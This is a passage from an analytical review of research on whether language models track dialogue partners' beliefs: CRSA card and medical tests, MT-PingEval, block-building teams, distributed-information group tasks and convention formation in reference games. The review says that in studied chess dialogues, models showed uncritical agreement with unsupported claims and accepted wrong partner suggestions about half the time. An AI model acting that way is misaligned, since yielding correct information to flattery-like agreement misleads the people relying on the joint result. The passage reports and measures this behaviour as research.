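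The 2.5 per cent rise for repeated text looks too low, though. In the example above, a sentence said three times scores 1 bit in total, twice as much as a sentence said once. With the default settings, which give a fully relevant sentence a $w/\sigma^2$ of 4, the increase would still be 59 per cent. Such a small rise suggests that the program discards exact duplicates before applying the update. If so, the test provides little evidence about answers that repeat a point in different words, as people and language models usually do.

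The score also has limited ability to distinguish true answers from false ones. He and colleagues wrote pairs of answers that differed in one fact, such as the capital of Germany, and checked which scored higher. With the default settings and embedding model, the true answer scored higher in about 66 per cent of pairs. Giving more weight to relevance raised this to as much as 93 per cent, and a larger embedding model raised it further. They treat factual accuracy as a separate property that needs its own test.

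The more basic problem for tracking a listener is that the calculation doesn't include one. He and colleagues acknowledge that the score isn't meant to equal the user's change of belief, since the user may know things that never appear in the transcript. Each update also either adds precision or leaves it unchanged, so each turn's gain is zero or more and the score can't fall. They chose this deliberately by fixing $\sigma^2$ in advance, and point out that other Bayesian models can become less certain when evidence conflicts.

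In the HCRC MapTask, a collection of recorded conversations, one person guides another along a route. Their maps differ in places, and neither can see the other's. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) describes a case in which the guide's map has two parked vans and the follower's has only one. The guide says to go to the parked van, meaning the one missing from the follower's map. The follower agrees and heads for the other, until the guide says "No!" An embedding-based score would rate the instruction as relevant and new, even though it misled the follower. If the follower's probability for the intended van dropped from 25 per cent to 5 per cent, her information gain would be −2.3 bits.

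To detect this, an evaluator has to know what each partner took the words to mean. Li and colleagues used GPT-5 to infer both partners' interpretations of about 13,000 expressions from the transcripts. According to *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026), which uses the same data, the partners meant the same landmark in 72.1 per cent of cases, whether they did was still unresolved in 26.0 per cent, and in 1.8 per cent they believed they agreed but had different landmarks in mind. At that rate, even a loss of 2.3 bits per misunderstanding would lower the average gain by only 0.04 bits, so an evaluator has to examine the gains turn by turn to find misunderstandings.

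## How much does belief tracking add in the Collaborative Rational Speech Act experiments?

Estienne and colleagues tested CRSA on a simulated card game and on scripted conversations between a doctor and a patient. Tracking the partner's private meaning helped in the card game but made almost no difference in the published version of the doctor-patient test.

### The card game

The simulation used six cards instead of the two in the example above, and each round lasted six turns. No language model or human takes part, and both players are tables of probabilities updated by formula. Estienne and colleagues ran 500 rounds with alpha at 2.5 and compared seven variants:

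| Variant | Reasons about the speaker's choice of words | Keeps a belief about the partner's hand | Lexicon depends on earlier turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRSA | Yes | Yes | No |
| CRSA-W | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| YRSA | Yes | No | No |
| YRSA-W | Yes | No | Yes |
| Literal | No | No | No |
| Literal-W | No | No | Yes |
| Prior | Ignores the dialogue | No | No |

CRSA and YRSA differ only in the partner belief, so comparing them shows what the belief adds. CRSA had the highest accuracy and information gain at this alpha and at every other tested alpha above 1. Its results also varied less from round to round.

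The paper plots its results as curves without listing the values, but some can be calculated from the rules of the game. A player who ignores the dialogue is right exactly a third of the time. On the first turn there is no history, so CRSA and YRSA are the same model. Both are right 62 per cent of the time and gain 0.56 bits on average, out of a possible 1.70. The literal listener is also right 62 per cent of the time and gains 0.52 bits. Reasoning about the speaker therefore adds very little at the start, and any lead CRSA has over YRSA on later turns comes from using the history.

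The size of that lead is harder to interpret. The information gain axis extends down to −5, which suggests that at least one baseline did far worse than a player who ignored the dialogue. A YRSA listener paired with a YRSA speaker would gain 0.56 bits on every turn. So either a baseline had to interpret words from a speaker who followed different rules, or the history-dependent lexicon sometimes left a player with nothing true to say. In both cases, the baseline would look worse than a sensible player that had no belief about its partner.

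The list also lacks a literal listener with a memory, which would rule out any hand that conflicted with the partner's past words without considering why she chose them. CRSA's lead over YRSA shows that forgetting hurts performance, but a simple memory might recover much of the loss.

With the history-dependent lexicon, which has a rule against going back to an earlier position, CRSA did no better or worse, but YRSA-W seemed to improve as the conversation went on. Estienne and colleagues conclude that CRSA already captures what the rule encodes, which is plausible. A hand-written rule about repetition can thus partly replace a partner belief, at least in a game this simple.

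### One dialogue in detail

Estienne and colleagues plot the speaker's belief about the listener's hand at each turn of one round. Player A holds AABBAA and player B holds 221212, so the A1 card is at position 5. A says "position 1", B says "position 5", and each repeats "position 5". A then says "position 2", and B answers "position 5" again.

A's "position 2" is true of her hand but doesn't help B. The Collaborative Rational Speech Act (CRSA) paper explains that the program draws utterances at random from the speaker's distribution instead of always choosing the most likely one, and suggests that this can serve as exploration. Noise seems a better description, because the CRSA gain covers one turn at a time and doesn't reward exploration.

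The stray remark does show what the memory is for. Under the YRSA rules, a B who forgets earlier turns gives position 5 a probability of 0.28 after A's first utterance and 0.97 after her second. After "position 2" he is back at 0.28, and his favourite answer is that there is no A1 card, at 0.44. The CRSA player keeps the earlier evidence and returns to position 5. (The history-dependent lexicon would have forbidden this correct reply, because A had named another position in between.)

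By turn 6, the hand that B considers most likely is close to A's but not identical. Estienne and colleagues say this is because nobody has said "position 6". A has named positions 1, 5 and 2, so B's top guess is presumably AABBAB. The mistake is harmless because B has a 2 at position 6, so A's letter there can't affect where the A1 card is.

The paper presents the plot as support for interpreting these numbers as beliefs. That is reasonable, but the plot shows only one round, and its colour scale stops at about 0.2, so B was far from certain even about the hand it rated most likely. The average probability given to the partner's true hand over all 500 rounds would be a better test, but the paper doesn't report it.

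### Doctors, patients and a small language model

The medical test uses a language model, LLaMA 3.2 1B Instruct, as the starting speaker. The conversations come from *MDDial* (Macherla, Luo and colleagues, 2023), a dataset made by filling sentence templates with symptoms and diagnoses from structured records. A patient opens with a symptom or two ("I have been feeling chills and fever"), the doctor asks about others one at a time, the patient says yes or no, and the doctor names a disease. The dataset covers 118 symptoms and 12 diseases, with about the same number of cases for each disease.

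At each turn, the language model scores a fixed set of candidate sentences. Its prompt contains the speaker's role, two example conversations and the dialogue so far. When the speaker is the patient, the prompt also lists the patient's symptoms.

In the published version, Estienne and colleagues obtained the joint prior by counting how often the symptoms that patients mention occur with each diagnosis. They gave the doctor only one possible private meaning because, they reasoned, a doctor always has the same medical background. The patient therefore has nothing to infer about the doctor, and only the doctor's belief about the patient can change during the conversation.

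### Two versions with different results

The first version of the paper, from July 2025, reported a large advantage for CRSA on 65 dialogues. The version published in November 2025 at the language-processing conference EMNLP used 1,878 dialogues and different measures, and the advantage almost disappeared.

| | CRSA | RSA | Literal |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, 65 dialogues: speaker entropy | 8.18 | 14.27 | 18.00 |
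| July 2025, 65 dialogues: listener entropy | 2.19 | 2.86 | 3.29 |
| November 2025, 1,878 dialogues: speaker perplexity | 15.362 | 15.395 | 60.835 |
| November 2025, 1,878 dialogues: success rate | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.079 |

Lower is better in the first three rows. Speaker entropy is the log loss on the sentences in a dialogue, summed over its turns. Perplexity converts log loss into a number of equally likely options, so a speaker with a perplexity of 15 is as hard to predict as one who picks at random from 15 sentences. Listener entropy is the log loss on the true disease at the end of the dialogue. The success rate, which replaced listener entropy, is how often the disease the listener considers most likely is the right one.

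Three of the four printed formulas can't have produced these numbers:

- The formula for listener entropy has no logarithm. It averages probabilities and puts a minus sign in front, so it could only give values between −1 and 0.
- The formula for the success rate also has a minus sign, which would make every success rate negative.
- The perplexity formula adds up the log losses of a whole dialogue without dividing by the number of turns. If the dialogues resembled those in the first version, CRSA's perplexity would then be above 3,500. Presumably the program did divide.

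These look like errors in the write-up, and the intended measures are clear enough. The change of measures matters more, because the first version reports no success rate and the published version reports no log loss for the listener. Readers therefore can't check whether the same advantage shrank on more data. The method may also have changed. In the first version, the literal listener's probabilities came from replacing the disease in the doctor's last sentence with each of the alternatives, but the published version doesn't mention this step.

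In the published results, CRSA's perplexity is 0.2 per cent lower than RSA's, and their success rates are equal to three decimal places. The abstract says that CRSA behaves better than existing baselines, but on the medical data that holds only against the literal model, which plain RSA beats by almost the same margin.

### Below, at and above chance

CRSA, RSA and the literal model did not diagnose diseases measurably better than guessing. With 12 equally common diseases, guessing would be right 1/12 of the time (0.083). Over 1,878 dialogues, that is about 157 correct diagnoses, typically varying by about 12 in either direction by chance. CRSA and RSA each got about 160 right, and the literal model got about 148.

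On the 65 earlier dialogues, by contrast, CRSA does better than a listener who gives every disease the same probability, while RSA and the literal model do worse, if the logarithms were natural ones. That listener would have a log loss of 2.48, compared with 2.19 for CRSA, 2.86 for RSA and 3.29 for the literal model. This is the best evidence in either version that belief tracking helps when a language model is part of the system, but the sample is small, the results have no error bars, and the larger published test doesn't confirm them.

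Other models have done much better on these dialogues, so the dialogues contain enough information to work out the disease. Macherla and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, already old in 2023, and had them question simulated patients. GPT-2 reached an accuracy of 0.287 and DialoGPT 0.475. In *Leveraging Evidence-Guided LLMs to Enhance Trustworthy Depression Diagnosis*, Yuan, Tamo and colleagues (2025) gave the test dialogues to larger models and told them directly to diagnose. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.71, Claude 3 Haiku 0.57 and DeepSeek 7B 0.21. Prompts that required the models to list evidence and check diagnostic criteria raised these scores to 0.75, 0.69 and 0.48. The three protocols differ too much to rank the models, and every model here is well behind those of late 2026. But the score of 0.085 clearly reflects this particular set-up and not a limit on what language models can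 do.

A model can name the right disease without having followed the patient's answers. Macherla and colleagues also counted how often a model both named the right disease and asked about its symptoms. At a moderate relevance threshold, each model met both criteria in fewer than a fifth of the dialogues.

### Why CRSA and RSA came out level

Estienne and colleagues suggest that the doctor failed to form a useful estimate of the patient's private meaning. The doctor's belief stayed close to uniform at every step, and CRSA reduces to turn-by-turn RSA when the belief is uniform. They expect a stronger language model to provide a more informative starting speaker.

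The long, overlapping symptom lists in their prompts are a likely reason for the flat belief. In the first example conversation, the patient's private meaning is a list of 54 symptoms, including bloody stools, double vision and a runny nose, although the dialogue concerns only heartburn-like pain, stomach ache and acid reflux. The second example, a brain injury, lists 45 symptoms, 30 of which are also on the first list. If the lists for the test cases are similar, a model with a billion parameters has to distinguish them by a few items among dozens. It could easily give "Yes, sometimes" much the same probability under every list. By contrast, a model that said yes nine times in ten when the symptom was on the list, and one time in ten when it wasn't, would let the doctor multiply the odds by nine after each answer.

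A stronger model wouldn't fix everything, because giving the doctor a single private meaning has a further consequence. Write $m_D$ for that meaning and $m_P$ for the patient's. When the doctor speaks, the CRSA listener rule becomes

$$L_t(y \mid u, w_t, m_P) \propto P(m_D, m_P, y)\,S_t(u \mid w_t, m_D) \propto P(y \mid m_P)$$

The doctor's sentence has the same probability whatever the disease is, so it cancels out. Under this rule, even "I believe you are having rhinitis" gives the patient no information about the disease. Since no sentence is more informative than another, a doctor with no utterance costs chooses evenly among the candidates. CRSA and RSA must therefore behave identically on every doctor's turn, however good the doctor's belief about the patient is. That belief can make a difference only when the patient speaks and the doctor interprets the answer.

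This also makes RSA's own benefit uncertain. The fall in perplexity from 60.8 to 15.4 may not come from reasoning about the listener, because the rules replace the language model's probabilities with equal ones on the doctor's turns, and with nearly equal ones on the patient's turns if her words carry little information about the disease. Choosing at random from about 15 sentences would give a perplexity of about 15. Estienne and colleagues don't report the number of candidates per turn, so we can't tell whether RSA did better than random choice.

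*On the Same Wavelength?* provides better evidence that RSA can help a language model. In its game, a speaker gives a clue to a hidden value on a scale. Language models gave better clues with RSA than when prompted directly or told to reason step by step first. Each clue is a single turn, so the improvement can't come from tracking beliefs across a conversation.

Nobody appears to have repeated either CRSA experiment or run the medical one with a stronger model. The closest later work is the drone-alert simulation by Das and colleagues, but it doesn't use the CRSA equations.

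## Do language models use extra turns to share private information?

In the medical dialogues, only the patient had anything to reveal. In a harder test, every player has private information and the language models talk freely, without RSA equations. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a photograph, and Alice has to say whether hers shows more beads than his. Bob could describe his photograph at length and never mention beads. If Alice asks "How many beads?", the reply "three" is all she needs. Asking and answering well requires Alice to work out what Bob can see that she can't, and Bob to work out what she needs to know.

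Unlimited words would spoil the test, because Bob could list everything in the photograph. *MT-PINGEVAL* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits how much the players can say and uses pictures and tables that are hard to describe in a few words.

### A fixed number of tokens, split over more turns

Each player gets 128 tokens for the whole conversation, which lasts 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. The program divides each player's tokens equally among that player's turns. With two turns, one player sends up to 128 tokens and the other must answer immediately. With 16, each player has eight turns of up to 16 tokens. A model's reasoning before its message ("thinking") doesn't count toward the limit.

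Two players can do at least as well in 16 turns as in two, because they can split a long message into pieces and ignore the replies. Scores should therefore never fall with more turns, and they should rise if the players use each reply to choose what to say next.

Eisenstein and colleagues ran 1,000 examples of each of five games with models from 2024 and 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash (each with and without thinking), GPT-4o, Qwen-VL8B and Gemma3-12B.

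| Game | What each player sees | Task | Scores as turns increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | One position from the same game | Decide which position came first | Gemini without thinking improves somewhat; GPT-4o, Qwen and Gemma stay near chance (50%) |
| COVR | One photograph | Answer a question about both photographs | Mostly flat |
| MD3 | Describer: one photograph. Guesser: six | Find the described photograph, or report no match | Fall for every model |
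| Tangram | Describer: one abstract shape. Guesser: four | Find the described shape, or report no match | Fall for every model |
| Name-game | A table of 9, 16 or 25 people | Find the one person in both tables | Rise |

The rise in the name-game's success rate with more turns is mostly luck. If each player has nine people and names one at random, at least one player names the shared person 21 per cent of the time. If each names four, this rises to 69 per cent without any reasoning. At 16 turns, a program that proposed a random person every turn beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking.

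The most striking result is the fall in the picture games, which happened because the players stopped early. On MD3, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 turns on average, so the two players together used less than a quarter of their tokens. The prompt had told the guesser that asking was better than guessing wrongly, but a guesser can notice that two of its own pictures fit the description without modeling the describer. Overconfidence alone, which Zhang and colleagues found in other models, would produce the same fall.

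Scores that stay flat as turns are added are harder to interpret. In chess, a player can say how many pieces are left and how far the pawns have advanced in one short message, leaving little to add later. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to count pieces, and with thinking and eight turns it was right 91.4 per cent of the time. Eisenstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate in advance how much interaction a game needs, since a stronger player may need less. On COVR, Gemini 2.5 Pro without thinking improved from 53.2 per cent at two turns to 59.3 at 16, while the thinking version fell from 61.5 to 58.8. They suggest that thinking and talking may sometimes serve the same purpose.

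Newer Gemini Flash models showed similar trends. When the total number of tokens was allowed to grow with the number of turns, Gemini 3.5 Flash got better at chess, but there was still no consistent gain on the picture games or COVR. So the tight word limit can't fully explain the lack of improvement on those tasks.

### How people do on the pictures

In an earlier study, pairs of people playing with the MD3 pictures succeeded 86 to 91 per cent of the time, more often than any of the models. Their game had 12 wrong pictures instead of six, which made it harder, but the described picture was always present and they had no limit on words or turns.

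Eisenstein and colleagues also conclude that people were more efficient, averaging about 60 words per game between the two players. I would put much less weight on this, partly because they counted words for people and tokens for models. Sixty words is roughly 78 tokens, and each model player used fewer than 50 tokens in almost every setting, so a pair used fewer than 100. The people were also speaking aloud, and most of their dialogues include an "okay" or an "um".

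### Apologies and uncritical agreement

The models may fail because they are too agreeable and give up correct private information when a partner contradicts it, but this doesn't explain the differences in score between strong and weak players. In the eight-turn chess dialogues, a language model acting as judge found uncritical agreement, or acceptance of an unsupported claim, in 16 to 20 per cent of dialogues, and the rates were similar for both groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking apologized in 19.6 per cent of its dialogues. In a dialogue from Gemini 2.5 Flash, one player apologizes for misspeaking about a bishop and then repeats the same claim, which gives the partner nothing to revise.

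Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what happened when one player suggested an answer without committing to it. Accepted suggestions were right 90 per cent of the time for Flash and 95 per cent for Pro, compared with overall accuracies of 83.4 and 91.4 per cent, so agreement is unlikely to be the main cause of failure. It can still do harm, since partners accepted at least about half of the wrong suggestions.

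### Three directors and one builder

VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, tested larger teams. Three directors each see one side of a target structure of coloured blocks, which sits on a three-by-three grid and is up to three layers high. A builder who can't see the target follows one instruction per turn, placing or removing a block. Everyone sees the board. A game lasts 20 turns. Some boards start partly built, so the score is the rise in completion, the percentage of target blocks in the right place.

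| Who sees what | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One builder, no directors, all three views | +62.4 | +63.5 |
| Full team, everyone sees all three views | +10.1 | +16.1 |
| Full team, separate views, with a tool for exploring moves | +5.8 | +6.5 |

The team with separate views gained 7.9 points with GPT-5.4-mini directors and a GPT-4.1-mini builder. GPT-5.6-Luna, a newer model, scored 62.9 and 12.8 in the two conditions with full information, no better than GPT-5.4-mini.

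Most of the drop in score occurs even when no information is private. Going from one builder to a team lowers the score by around 50 points, and separating the team's views lowers it by another 4 to 10. The 4-point drop is within the margin of error.

The 50-point gap doesn't isolate how much having to talk lowers scores. Each turn, a program that knew the target also gave the lone builder three legal moves, so the builder could have done well by picking from that list. The teams had no such list, and a fair comparison would give it to both or to neither.

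The starting board also had a large effect that the averages don't show. In 200 practice games with GPT-4.1-mini in every role, teams gained 28 points when they started from an empty board but lost 4.9 when the first two layers were already correct, because they took apart finished work.

### Telling the builder how to listen

VanderHoeven and colleagues also prompted the builder either to act as a literal listener and take each message at face value, or to act as a pragmatic listener and consider which director was most informative and whether anything was false, off-task or unclear. The exploration tool interprets each director's instruction separately and estimates how far it would advance the structure towards the target. Each cell below gives the rise in completion with the tool, then without it.

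| Prompt | GPT-4.1-mini in every role | GPT-5.4-mini directors, GPT-4.1-mini builder | GPT-5.4-mini in every role |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 5.8 / 1.4 | 7.9 / 5.4 | 6.5 / 3.6 |
| Literal | 6.4 / 2.3 | 5.9 / 4.5 | 7.8 / 3.9 |
| Pragmatic | 8.7 / −0.1 | 8.4 / 4.7 | 8.3 / 2.5 |

In all three pairings, the pragmatic prompt raised the score with the tool and lowered it without the tool. Only the gain from 5.8 to 8.7 was statistically significant, and barely so (p ≈ 0.05). VanderHoeven and colleagues infer that prompting adds so little for GPT-5.4-mini directors because they already write instructions that a literal builder can follow. That explanation would fit RSA, but the differences are too small to establish it.

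Rewording the prompts weakens the case further. On a sample of six structures with GPT-4.1-mini in every role, a second pair of prompts gave 6.8 points for pragmatic and 4.5 for literal, but a third pair reversed the order, with 4.8 for pragmatic and 9.3 for literal. The tool helped under every wording, but it rates moves by progress towards the target, which the builder isn't supposed to know. This gives the builder information that no director gave, so the tool's benefit may not come from better reasoning about what the directors meant.

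### Which bad instructions do the damage

An instruction can violate Grice's principles of conversation in four ways. VanderHoeven and colleagues predicted that false or irrelevant instructions would make moves fail outright, because no correct move matches them. They predicted that ambiguous instructions, or ones that give too much or too little information, would lead to legal but wrong moves.

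| Fault | How they measured it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| False | A judge model compared the block, its size and its layer with the director's view | Moves succeeded more often when more of the three were right |
| Irrelevant | A director with a finished wall asked for a change to it, and the builder obeyed | Successful moves fell from 73 to 48% (GPT-4.1-mini builder) and from 82 to 65% (GPT-5.4-mini) |
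| Too long | Words per message | More failed moves for the GPT-4.1-mini builder with a wordy Qwen3.5-9B director; no clear effect for GPT-5.4-mini |
| Ambiguous | Two instructions in one turn | Almost no effect |

"Successful" here means that the move was legal, not that it was right.

False and irrelevant instructions did the most harm, as predicted. A director could avoid both without any beliefs about the builder. It can tell that a wall is finished just by comparing its own view with the board, both of which are in its prompt.

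### Other reasons for failing

Much of the difficulty is spatial. VanderHoeven and colleagues built their study on a simulator from *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026). *CRAFT* tested 15 models as directors, with GPT-4o-mini as the builder. For nearly all of them, the most common failure was putting a block in the wrong layer. A director may correctly identify the information the builder needs and still miscount the layers.

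Poor planning is another cause. Three directors would each notice a different mistake and ask the builder to remove a different block, but the builder could make only one move per turn. Nath and colleagues call the result a correction spiral. Directors that made more use of what only they could see asked for more removals, and their teams made less progress. The proprietary models scored higher than the open-weight ones on taking account of other players (0.64 against 0.50, as judged by GPT-4o-mini) but made less overall progress (0.39 against 0.53). Gemini 3 Flash completed 72 per cent of the structure, Mistral-7B 67 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 33 per cent.

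I don't think that ranking measures communication skill, because a director could do well just by not interfering with the builder. On each turn, the builder could choose from up to five moves that a program had verified as progress. If it had ignored the directors and picked any of those moves, it could have placed about 20 of the roughly 23 blocks, more than any team managed.

Performance also depends on how well models follow instructions. In MT-PingEval, some models failed to answer on their last turn until Eisenstein and colleagues added reminders, and models playing chess often exceeded the token limit, so their messages were cut off.

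A test with no spatial element separates some of these causes. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) ask groups of agents, usually four, to make a choice such as where to evacuate a town. The facts that all the agents have favour a wrong option, and they can find the right one only by pooling the facts that each holds alone. Nobody tells them that their information differs. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent with all the facts.

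When every agent had to disclose everything in the first round, accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So these models could reason with the facts once they had them, but they didn't bring them up on their own. This omission looks more like a failure to consider what others might not know than anything in the block game does.

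Models' failure to share private information doesn't prove that they lack beliefs about their partners, because people have such beliefs and don't always use them. On three of the tasks, human groups' accuracy rose from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent after discussion, well below the 60.4 per cent that individuals reached with all the facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which human groups spent much more time on the facts they all had than on the facts only one member had.

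### When more discussion helped

Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's accuracy on the same three tasks rose from 10.8 per cent with five rounds of discussion to 23.3 per cent with 15, then fell to 13.3 per cent with 20, though the error bars are wide enough that the fall may be noise. Discussion helped Gemini 2.5 Pro far more, raising its accuracy across the full set of tasks by 45 percentage points to 67 per cent.

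How agents use their turns seems to matter more than how many they get. Li and colleagues tried a routine in which each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the current favourite might be wrong, then sums up and votes. With this routine, GPT-4.1 rose from 3.7 to 80 per cent, and two Gemini models reached 73 and 74 per cent. The routine has no step in which agents estimate what others know.

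Studies disagree on whether stronger models will close the gap by themselves. Li and colleagues found that neither model size nor individual accuracy reliably predicted how well a group did. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that must coordinate with private information to one model acting alone. The performance lost to coordination shrank steadily as models became more capable, and prompting aimed at each stage of the collaboration recovered a substantial part of the loss. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, so I would treat the low scores as results for the particular systems tested, and Sun and colleagues' trend as a reason to expect higher scores from newer models.

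Training can help too. Chen and colleagues' information rewards also cover questions, so a request is rewarded according to how much a truthful answer would help the team. CRSA's one-turn gain lacks this incentive. After training, Qwen3-8B disclosed 74.3 per cent of its private facts on Li and colleagues' tasks, up from 68.5, and its score rose from 64 to 75 per cent. Prompting models to reason about their teammates' beliefs barely changed Qwen3-8B's total over seven tasks and lowered the totals of two smaller models.

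The trained models may have learned to track what their teammates don't know, or only to say more. The share of private facts disclosed can't distinguish these, because an agent that recites everything it knows would score 100 per cent. Telling them apart would require a test that uses partners who already know different things and penalizes repeating what a partner knows.

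## Do language models adapt to a particular partner?

Games in which the same two partners repeatedly describe the same things are useful for studying adaptation, because the pair often settles on words that mean little to anyone else.

### How people settle on a label

A speaker might first describe an abstract figure as "an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and, a few rounds later, just say "martini". Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, studied this shortening in 83 pairs who typed messages about twelve tangrams, figures made of simple geometric shapes. One partner described each figure and the other picked it out. Each figure came up six times. The labels became more stable within each pair, but different pairs ended up with different labels for the same figure.

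Directors shortened their description of a figure more when the matcher had picked it correctly last time than when the matcher had got it wrong. The effect was specific to each figure, since a mistake on one didn't lead to a longer description of the next. Fatigue alone doesn't explain the shortening either. In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), 151 pairs used fewer words for five tangrams they saw in every round than for five others they saw only once.

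The labels are also specific to each partnership. *From partners to populations* reprints data from a 1992 experiment by Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs and Herbert Clark, in which a newcomer replaced the matcher after six rounds. Directors went back to long descriptions and then shortened them again.

The paper argues that descriptions get shorter because the director becomes more certain about what words mean to this partner. Suppose there are two objects, and the director thinks that each of two words has a 55 per cent chance of suggesting the right one to her matcher and a 45 per cent chance of suggesting the wrong one. If she uses one word, she misleads him 45 per cent of the time. If she uses both, she misleads him only when both suggest the wrong object, which happens about 20 per cent of the time. Half the time the words conflict and he learns nothing, but that is less harmful than a false belief.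 Each time he chooses correctly, she becomes surer of both words, until one word is as safe as two and takes less effort. Copying can't explain the shortening, since a speaker who only repeated earlier wording would keep the long description.

A model that adapted as people do would use fewer words over time and keep the ones that worked, and it would do both in response to a particular partner. Most tests measure length and wording, which are much easier to measure than whether the model changed them in response to its partner.

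### Shortening by prompt and by training

In *Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024), five language models each described four similar photographs six times to GPT-4, and none shortened its descriptions without being told to. When the prompt gave only the rules of the game, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus wrote longer messages as the game went on, while IDEFICS and LLaVA-1.5 repeated theirs. When told to shorten their messages, the three stronger models did so but kept introducing new words. They resembled human speakers only when the prompt also told them to reuse words from earlier messages and to stop changing a message once they couldn't shorten it further.

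*Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which partners work out which photographs they have in common. GPT-4.1 pairs scored 15.0 out of 18 and human pairs scored 16.6, but the GPT-4.1 pairs used 800 words per game, compared with 338 for the human pairs. GPT-4.1 also gained points by mirroring its partner's answers when both partners happened to have the same correct answers.

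Training can teach models to shorten their references without being told to in the prompt. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) trained models on examples of people shortening their references, which helped, but the models still performed worse than people. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) used no human examples of shortening. Its speaker, based on Gemma-3-12B, writes four descriptions of a picture, and a listener model guesses from each one. The speaker is then trained to prefer the shortest description that led to a correct guess over every description that was longer or that failed. Both models have the game so far in their prompts, so a short label that would fail in the first round may succeed in the fourth, and the speaker can learn from this when a short label is enough.

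In games with human listeners, the trained speaker's messages became 41 per cent shorter for photographs, while success rose by 16 per cent. For tangrams, they became 29 per cent shorter, and success rose by 27 per cent. The speaker had to be trained for both success and brevity. When Vaduguru and colleagues trained a speaker only for success, its messages grew 7 per cent longer over the game, and training only for brevity brought a GPT-5-mini listener's accuracy close to chance.

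This is good evidence that a fairly small model can learn to shorten its descriptions usefully when it is rewarded for brevity. It is weaker evidence that the speaker tracks the listener's beliefs, because the speaker has no separate model of the listener. Averages like these also don't show whether the speaker responds to the listener's guesses or shortens its description whenever a picture is repeated.

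### Real pairs and pseudo-dyads

Two partners may use the same words because they have adapted to each other, or because anyone like them would describe the object that way. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations with pseudo-dyads, which are control pairs whose members come from two different real pairs and so share a task but no history with each other.

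The human data came from 42 recorded games in the KTH Tangrams collection. One player describes one of 20 coloured pieces on a board and the other guesses which it is. A correct guess earns a point and the players swap roles, while a wrong guess loses two points and the round continues. Wang and colleagues had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play the same game in text, with a two-letter tag on each piece so the guesser could name its choice.

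To build a pseudo-dyad, a program takes a round from one pair and looks for a matching round from another:

- The target must be the same, meaning the same outline for people and the same piece for agents.
- The two rounds can be at most two places apart in their sessions.
- The rounds should have a similar number of turns and the same outcome, but the program relaxes these two conditions if it finds no match.

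The program uses each real pair at most once, and it produced 21 human pseudo-dyads with 204 rounds and 20 agent pseudo-dyads with 238 rounds. Wang and colleagues then removed common words, merged near-equivalents such as "angular shape" and "angled form", and counted the turns that contained at least one expression used by both members of a pair.

| | Human pairs | GPT-5 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Real pairs / rounds | 42 / 3,288 | 45 / 905 |
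| Successful rounds | 99.79% | 95.03% |
| Turns per correct guess | About 5 at first, about 2 later | About 2 throughout |
| Content words late in the session, compared with the start | About 30% | About 90% |
| Describer's words at first and second mention of a piece | 29.0, then 15.3 | 71.7, then 69.1 |
| Odds ratio for shared wording, real pairs against pseudo-dyads | 6.85 | 1.26 (95% interval 0.99 to 1.61) |

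In human pairs, about one turn in five contained a shared expression, while pseudo-dyads, made up of speakers who hadn't talked to each other, hardly ever had one. In agents, the average share was nearly the same for real pairs (0.979) and pseudo-dyads (0.982). The agents usually succeeded, but they didn't become more efficient, and they failed more often later in the session.

The near-identical averages for agents leave open whether history affected their wording, because both are so close to 1 that there was almost no room for a difference. Agents wrote about 59 tokens per turn and people about seven, and a description as long as the agents' will almost inevitably contain something the partner has also said. An odds ratio as large as the human one would raise the starting rate of 98.2 per cent by only 1.5 percentage points. The reported interval also looks too narrow. Only about nine turns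 in the agent pseudo-dyads can have lacked a shared expression, and a rough calculation from so few gives an interval of about 0.6 to 2.6.

Some of the human gap may reflect session length. Real human sessions averaged 78 rounds, but their pseudo-dyads had only about ten, which gave the two members far fewer chances to use the same expression. The mismatch was smaller for agents, at 20 rounds against 12. The comparison would be fairer if the real sessions were cut down to the matched rounds.

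The game rewarded neither the agents nor the human players for brevity, but talking takes people effort, and their sessions lasted 15 minutes. Wang and colleagues argue that the lack of a reward could explain why the agents' descriptions stayed long, but not why their wording didn't depend on the partner. That is right in principle, but in practice the long descriptions pushed the overlap to its ceiling, so this experiment can't separate the length of the descriptions from whether their wording depended on the partner.

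Agent sessions were also short, because the controller ended them as soon as an agent revealed a tag. Agents described each piece they encountered 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 for people. Having fewer repeat mentions can't fully explain the difference in description length, since people had nearly halved their descriptions by the second mention, while agents had cut theirs by only 3.6 per cent. All the agents saw boards from the same human session, and GPT-5 was the only model in the full experiment.

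The firmest result is that high overlap in wording between two agents is not evidence that they have adapted to each other. GPT-5 agents with no shared history had wording in common in about 98 per cent of turns.

### Understanding another group's shorthand

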